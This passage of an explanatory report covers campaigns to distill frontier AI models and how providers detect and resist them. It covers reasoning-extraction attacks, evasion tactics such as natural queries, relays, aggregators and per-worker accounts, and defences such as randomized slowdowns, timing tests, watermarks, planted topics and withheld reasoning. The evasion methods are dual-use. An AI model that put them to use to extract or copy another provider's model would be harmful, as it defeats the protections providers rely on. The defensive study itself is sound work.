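Anthropic may have learned about some campaigns from more direct evidence than the extraction queries. It says that SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and monitor its training runs, and that Zhipu's employees switched models because they judged the new ones to have weaker safeguards. Ordinary extraction queries would not reveal either fact. Engineers who ask Claude for help with distilling it reveal their purpose to Anthropic, and a more careful company could use a different model for that work.

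### OpenAI's case and the government advisory

OpenAI's main public case also involved hidden reasoning. *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which OpenAI published on 30 September 2026, describes a campaign whose earliest observed activity was in the first week of July. The operators manipulated their exchanges with the models to obtain reasoning that OpenAI withholds from users, without breaking its encryption or getting into its databases. This manipulation set their prompts apart from ordinary questions, whatever subjects the prompts covered. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, the company linked parts of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot but offered no hard evidence.

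The same month, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The agencies accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's name outside China) of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

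The agencies recommend watching for three signs in particular: heavy use relative to the price of a subscription, new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, and traffic on the scale of a large company's. The advisory describes companies buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers, which fits the first sign. All three signs depend on volume, so they can help detect accounts that send hundreds of requests a day, like Alibaba's, but the relay's accounts would probably have shown none of them.

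The advisory also describes practices that weaken the other signals. Some companies send requests through aggregators, which offer many models through one interface and automatically obscure information about the user. Companies also split their traffic among several providers, so each sees only part of a campaign. The agencies therefore urge model developers, cloud platforms and aggregators to compare what they see. Anthropic said in February that industry partners who had observed the same actors helped it confirm some attributions.

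### What the reported success rates measure

In October 2026, Anthropic announced that new measures had cut the number of reasoning tokens distillers extract by around 90 to 99%, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026). An attacker who collects only ordinary answers could continue to collect as many as before without affecting that figure. Anthropic also cannot count what it loses to distillers it hasn't identified.

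许 reports that the false-alarm rate below 0.1% belongs to the classifier for reasoning extraction, which blocks, for example, requests to restate the reasoning in another form. If so, the rate is just as specific. But 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出新防护措施，模型蒸馏攻击窃取数据量最高降低 99%*, attributes it to the security system as a whole. Neither says what the rate is a percentage of. It is probably requests, because 许 also reports that Anthropic charges for blocked requests only when the safeguard that blocked them has a rate below 0.1%. Anthropic can still block and charge for legitimate requests, as Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) notes.

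A false positive rate usually means the share of legitimate requests that are blocked. At a rate of 0.1%, a service with 100 million legitimate requests a day would wrongly block 100,000 of them. Some people instead use the term for the share of blocked requests that were legitimate, in which case a million blocked requests would include only 1,000 mistakes. Neither meaning measures the share of extraction attempts a classifier detects, since a classifier that never blocked anything would have no false positives.

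Even attempts to obtain reasoning can be hard to distinguish from legitimate use. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), an issue brief from an industry body, notes that each of the common methods it lists also has benign uses. Extraction through natural queries need not use any of these methods.

许 reports that Anthropic also banned tens of thousands of accounts linked to distillation, some of them less than two hours after they began their attacks. The two-hour figure describes only the fastest bans among the accounts that Anthropic caught. It is also a poor guide to how quickly a provider could detect extraction through natural queries. A single request may be enough to reveal an attempt to extract reasoning, whereas Khilar's monitor needed a week of traffic from many accounts to find a pattern in ordinary-looking questions.

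OpenAI has reported even larger numbers of bans, removing thousands of coordinated accounts in some weeks and tens of thousands in others, according to 新智元. A rise in bans could mean that OpenAI is catching a larger share of campaigns, that there are more campaigns, or that attackers are replacing lost accounts faster. Anthropic says that when it banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to another pool.

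One of OpenAI's figures does count failures. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026) reports that, in internal tests, attempts to extract reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI ran the attacks itself, so it could count the ones that worked. But the tests measured whether the model revealed its reasoning, not whether OpenAI would have noticed a campaign. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, the November post behind these figures, treats campaign detection and resistance to reasoning extraction as separate measures of progress.

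### Why the record gives no detection rate

Most of the exposed campaigns had repeated prompts, attempts to obtain hidden reasoning, shared infrastructure, or some combination of these. The record contains no undetected campaigns, so it doesn't show whether campaigns usually have these features or whether detectors usually catch the ones that do.

Suppose providers have caught 50 campaigns, 45 with repeated prompts and 5 with natural queries. There might have been 50 campaigns of each kind, with providers catching 90% of the repetitive ones and 10% of the natural ones. Or there might have been 90 repetitive campaigns and 10 natural ones, with providers catching half of each. Both cases produce the same record, but natural queries help attackers avoid detection only in the first.

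Comparing two lists of culprits might seem to solve the problem. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Anthropic has named seven companies and the government advisory names six, with five appearing on both lists. If Anthropic's list includes five-sixths of the advisory's companies, it might also include five-sixths of all the companies involved, which would make the total

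7 × 6 / 5 = 8.4.

The two lists already name eight companies, so an estimate of 8.4 would mean that hardly any are missing. But the method assumes that the lists are independent and that every company is equally easy to catch. The lists are not independent, because Anthropic shares its findings with the authorities. Both may also depend on the same kinds of evidence. If so, companies that used natural queries and unconnected accounts could be missing from both lists, and the estimate would stay at 8.4 however many of them there were.

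Providers have also published only some of the cases they have found. Anthropic describes the cases in its September report as notable and novel examples, not typical ones. Its account of Moonshot doesn't mention Claude Fable 5, but the advisory says Moonshot extracted significant data from that model.

Providers also differ in how hard they look for extraction. 许 reports that Anthropic gave up meaningful revenue by refusing trillions of tokens of traffic from distillers. According to 许, the company thinks it is easier for a provider to do nothing, because distillers are paying customers. A provider that has published no cases may not have looked for any.

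Some extraction involves no query campaign for a provider to detect. Anthropic says that SenseTime bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Those people had used Claude through applications and routing services that logged and sold their conversations. They asked questions for their own reasons, and the copying began only after Claude had answered.

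## Whether a provider can learn more by intervening than by watching

The earlier sections assumed that the provider only watches. Because it runs the service, it can also change something and see which accounts react. A campaign's accounts and ordinary customers' accounts may look identical while the service runs normally, yet respond differently when the provider slows some of their requests. The limits described there apply to whatever records the provider has, but an intervention produces new records that may distinguish the two groups.

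A provider can also change its answers. It can mark them and look for the mark in a suspected copy, or make them less useful as training data.

### Slowing a suspected group

A provider may suspect some accounts, perhaps because they share a payment card, and want to know whether the same operator controls others. In the October 2026 study of query monitoring, Khilar proposes slowing the suspected accounts in randomly chosen weeks and checking whether a second set of accounts becomes busier in those weeks. An operator may move delayed work to accounts that still run at full speed, whereas unrelated customers have no reason to react to the slowdown.

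A coin flip decides whether each week is slow. Twelve flips can produce 4,096 schedules, or 4,094 after excluding the two in which every week is the same. Let Z be the schedule the provider used, Y the second set's traffic, and V(Z, Y) a measure of how much busier that set was in the slow weeks. The p-value is the share of all possible schedules that would have given at least as large a result:

p = (number of schedules Z′ with V(Z′, Y) ≥ V(Z, Y)) / 4,094.

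If the second set ignores the slowdowns, its traffic would have been the same under any schedule. The real schedule is then one of 4,094 equally likely draws, and the chance that it ranks among the top 40 is just under 1%. This is true however irregular the traffic is. A homework deadline in week five raises traffic that week under every schedule, and the calculation already allows for the chance that week five was a slowdown week. Unlike the monitors in earlier sections, this test doesn't take its threshold from past traffic, which changes and may already contain a campaign. However, the provider must choose both sets of accounts and the measure V before the first flip.

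Khilar simulated the test on WildChat traffic, with a campaign of 50 accounts submitting dataset problems. The provider used multi-outlier selection to choose which accounts to slow, then watched the 50 other accounts whose topics had shifted in the most similar direction and counted their mathematics questions. In 120 runs where the watched accounts did not react, the test raised one false alarm at the 1% level, about as many as expected. When the slowed group held about half of the colluding accounts, the test caught every campaign that moved the slowed accounts' work to the other half. It did not detect campaigns that left the work undone, but those campaigns lost 40% of their throughput.

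The test takes twelve weeks, but a small campaign can finish in one or two. The provider could not stop much earlier, because six weekly flips leave only 62 usable schedules, so the p-value cannot fall below 1.6%. Shorter periods would speed up the test, but Khilar simulated only weekly ones. Khilar also estimates that in populations of 5,000 to 7,552 accounts, a provider would slow 16 to 42 legitimate accounts for each campaign it detected. Like the ranking by timing, the test needs some suspected accounts to start from.

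### Delaying the end of an answer

Khilar's November timing study tests a much smaller intervention, which relies on extraction workers waiting for each answer before they send the next request. For each answer, the provider flips a secret coin and, on heads, delays the end by 150 milliseconds. If a worker is waiting for that answer, the worker's next request will also be late, even if it comes from another account.

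The provider looks at requests that other accounts in the suspected group start within a second of the model finishing an answer. It averages how long after the answer they start, and subtracts the average after tails from the average after heads. Some of these requests come from workers that were not waiting for this answer, which dilutes the effect. According to Khilar, the expected difference is

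πδ, where π = qF/(qF + λw).

δ is the delay, q is the probability that the worker's next request uses another account, F is the probability that it arrives within the window of w seconds, and λ is the rate of other requests. Suppose the worker always changes accounts, its next request arrives within one second 80% of the time, and the other workers send two requests a second. Then π = 0.8/2.8, or 0.29, and the expected difference is about 43 milliseconds. Khilar's formula for the noise implies that about 970 answers would put the difference four standard deviations above zero, which would take about eight minutes at two answers a second.

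The p-value again comes from the provider's own coin flips. To compute it, the provider randomly reassigns heads and tails many times on its own computer and counts how often the resulting difference is at least as large as the real one. Khilar tried the test on a small language model with simulated clients. The table shows how many standard deviations the result was above zero.

| Group of accounts | Normal server | Overloaded server |
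|---|---|---|
| Campaign, accounts chosen at random | 14.2 | 16.0 |
| Campaign, accounts used in rotation | 13.2 | 16.5 |
| Legitimate company with several accounts | 12.6 | 13.9 |
| Campaign, one account per worker | −1.9 | −0.2 |
| Relay, accounts chosen at random | 2.9 | 0.9 |

None of 50 random groups of independent customers had a p-value below 0.01 on either server. The relay's 2.9 did not recur in two later runs, and Khilar treats it as unexplained. The test doesn't flag campaigns that give each worker its own account, because the late request comes from the same account. It doesn't flag relays either, because their customers don't wait for one another's answers. Khilar's proof that no timing test can detect such campaigns holds even when the provider adds delays.

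The test added an average of 76 milliseconds to each answer, and the median answer on the overloaded server took 1.2% longer. A customer reading along would hardly notice the delay, because nearly all the text is already on the screen by then. Khilar recommends using the test only on accounts already under suspicion. Irregular pauses between requests can hide the effect.

### Connected accounts may have an innocent purpose

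The legitimate company reacted to the delays almost as strongly as the campaigns did. The slowdown test had the same problem. In Khilar's simulation, a legitimate team of 20 accounts that automatically moved work away from slow accounts set off the alarm in 82 to 98% of runs.

Randomisation limits how often the test flags accounts that don't react, but the team's accounts did react, so it does not prevent these alarms. Suppose a provider tests 100 suspected groups, of which 10 are campaigns that move their work, 30 are legitimate teams that do the same, and 60 are unrelated customers. If the test catches every campaign and flags 90% of the teams and 1% of the unrelated groups, it raises about 38 alarms, of which only 10 are for campaigns. The law-matching limit applies to reactions as well as queries, so if legitimate teams react exactly as campaigns do, no analysis of the reactions can tell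 them apart.

Khilar found the same problem with a test that adds markers to answers. In a simple simulation, each answer ended with one of four equivalent follow-up suggestions, chosen at random. If an account later asks a question that the provider suggested only to another account, the two may be sharing answers. When a campaign took 10% of its questions from such suggestions, the test detected it within four weeks 62% of the time. The test was exactly as likely to flag a legitimate team that shared answers, and it never detected a campaign with a fixed list of questions.

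All three tests can show that accounts work together. To learn whether someone is training a model on the answers, a provider needs evidence from that model.

### Marks that survive training

A provider can mark text by using a secret key to divide the possible next words into two halves at each step and making the model slightly favour one half. Readers are unlikely to notice, but a student model trained on the text can pick up the same preference. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* cites 2024 research by Sander and colleagues, who could detect marks in a student even when only a small fraction of its training text was marked.

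An attacker can't avoid such a mark by using natural queries, because the mark is in the answers. It could even show up in a model trained on transcripts bought from data vendors, as in the SenseTime case.

To test a suspected copy, the provider collects text from it and counts how often its words come from the favoured half. A model that never trained on marked text should choose them about 50% of the time. Suppose a copy does so 51% of the time. If the words are independent, the share of favoured words among *n* words has a standard deviation of 0.5/√n, so the excess reaches four standard deviations at

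n = (4 × 0.5/0.01)² = 40,000 words.

Anyone who can use the suspected model can collect that much text. If only a tenth of the student's training text carried the mark, and the preference shrank in proportion, to 50.1%, the test would need 4 million words. With access to the model's word probabilities, the provider could measure the preference directly and would need less text. The provider can't run the test if a company keeps its model private.

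Words in real text are not independent, so the provider should repeat the count with thousands of other random keys and check that the real key's count stands out. This guards against false alarms, as reassigning the coin flips does. But a positive result shows only that the model trained on marked text. People post chatbot answers online, so a company's model could pick up a weak mark from web pages even if the company never ran an extraction campaign.

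Marks also don't stop the copying. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* describes them as useful for attribution and legal action, and adds that most methods alter the model's answers.

### Leading attackers to useless knowledge

*Let Them Steal* (Dai and Dong, 2026) describes a defence that wastes an attacker's queries while the extraction is still under way. Some extraction programs choose their next question from terms in the previous answer. The defence gives each query a suspicion score based on its length, words such as "define" and "explain", and how long the session has lasted. Once the score passes a threshold, the defence adds a sentence about an obscure topic, such as an obsolete medical theory, to each answer. If the program asks about that topic, it gets a true answer that leads to more obscure topics, in a network of 1,500 topics.

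The attacker in the main experiment sent 500 queries to GPT-4.1 and trained an 8-billion-parameter student model on the answers. Across five medical, financial and legal benchmarks, the defence lowered the student's average agreement with GPT-4.1 from 44.0% to 37.8%. The defence flagged none of 8,242 legitimate queries, but these were benchmark questions scored one at a time, not real users' sessions. In a separate test of heavy legitimate users, the 95th percentile of the suspicion score reached 0.57, close to the threshold of 0.60.

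The defence works only if the attacker asks about the planted topics. On one medical benchmark, an attacker that built questions from earlier answers asked about them in 76% of its queries, and agreement fell by 7.8 points. An attacker that used a fixed pool, choosing the questions its student model was least confident in answering, asked about them in 30% of its queries, and agreement fell by 4.4 points. The defence had almost no effect when the attacker used a fixed list or imitated users' questions, so it offers little protection against natural queries.

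Planted facts of this kind are also poor evidence of copying because they are true and public, so a model could have learned them elsewhere. Khilar mentions a 2025 method by Wang and colleagues that instead plants backdoors, which are hidden responses to particular inputs that can reveal a copy.

### Making extra accounts less useful

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* describes a defence that weakens distillation without judging whether queries are malicious. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so asking it the same question twice usually gives two different answers. A student model can learn more from several independent solutions to a problem than from one. The defence groups questions by meaning, then sets the random numbers for each answer according to the group and how many questions the account has already asked in it.

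A customer with one account still gets new random numbers for every answer and sees no difference. But if ten accounts ask the same question, and it is each account's first in that group, they all get the same answer.

If K accounts send T queries each, the part of a student's error that comes from limited data normally shrinks as 1/√(KT). In the simplest version of the defence, every account receives the same sequence of outputs, so this part of the error shrinks only as 1/√T. With 100 accounts, it would be ten times as large as with independent answers. When questions fall into N groups, the rate becomes 1/√(NT), so the defence matters most when a campaign has many more accounts than question groups.

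The experiments compared students trained on independent answers with students trained under the defence.

| Test | Student | Before training | Independent answers | With the defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% |
| MATH | Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% |
| MATH | DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% |
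| HumanEval (programming) | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% |

The students kept between 56 and 81% of their gains. The test also favoured the defence, because the attacker asked each question in ten wordings. Natural queries would be less repetitive and cover more subjects, and according to the paper, the defence weakens as the number of question groups grows. Legitimate researchers who use many accounts to evaluate a model would also get less varied answers.

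Other defences change the text of the answers. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) found that most of them, including paraphrasing and poisoning, did surprisingly little even against naive attackers.

### Withholding the reasoning

The main argument for prioritizing output control over detection is that a provider can limit what attackers and customers receive even when it can't tell them apart. If the answers leave out what the student model most needs, natural queries and well-hidden accounts don't help the attacker.

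According to 许, Anthropic says that distillers are most interested in the reasoning Claude writes before it answers. In Anthropic's evaluation, a student model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems. A student trained on summaries scored 71.8%. 许 doesn't give the student's score before training, so it is hard to judge how much the summaries reduced the gain from training. If the student had started at 60%, the summaries would have preserved 58% of the gain from full reasoning. If it had started at 70%, they would have preserved only 17%.

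OpenAI reports a similar result for student models trained on programming and defensive security tasks (O'Shei, 2026, *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*). OpenAI and Anthropic have also restricted what customers can do with earlier reasoning. OpenAI's API discards earlier reasoning if a customer edits an earlier message, and new API accounts at Anthropic can't edit Claude's conversation history. Some developers had to update their software as a result.

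O'Shei objects that customers pay for the reasoning and need it to supervise agents, since it often shows the first sign that an agent is going wrong. If the reasoning is hidden, an agent may run longer before anyone notices a mistake.

It is also unclear how much of a model's value lies in its reasoning. *Defenses Against Stealing Reasoning Must Consider the Reasoning Boundary* cites conflicting results on whether distillation or reinforcement learning improves a student's reasoning more. The sampling experiments suggest that students can learn a great deal from ordinary answers. Students trained on independent answers gained 30 and 50 points on GSM8K, even though the teacher's separate reasoning mode was off. Some of that gain may come from eliciting abilities the students already had, but an attacker would still benefit from it.

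Making each answer less useful for training can also make detection easier, because the attacker needs more answers. If a defence cut every gain of Khilar's small student by a third, the attacker would need about 10,000 dataset questions to teach it as much as 3,000 did without the defence. The extra queries would be a serious burden for an attacker who has to open accounts and find suitable questions, but much less of one for a relay whose customers supply the questions and the money.
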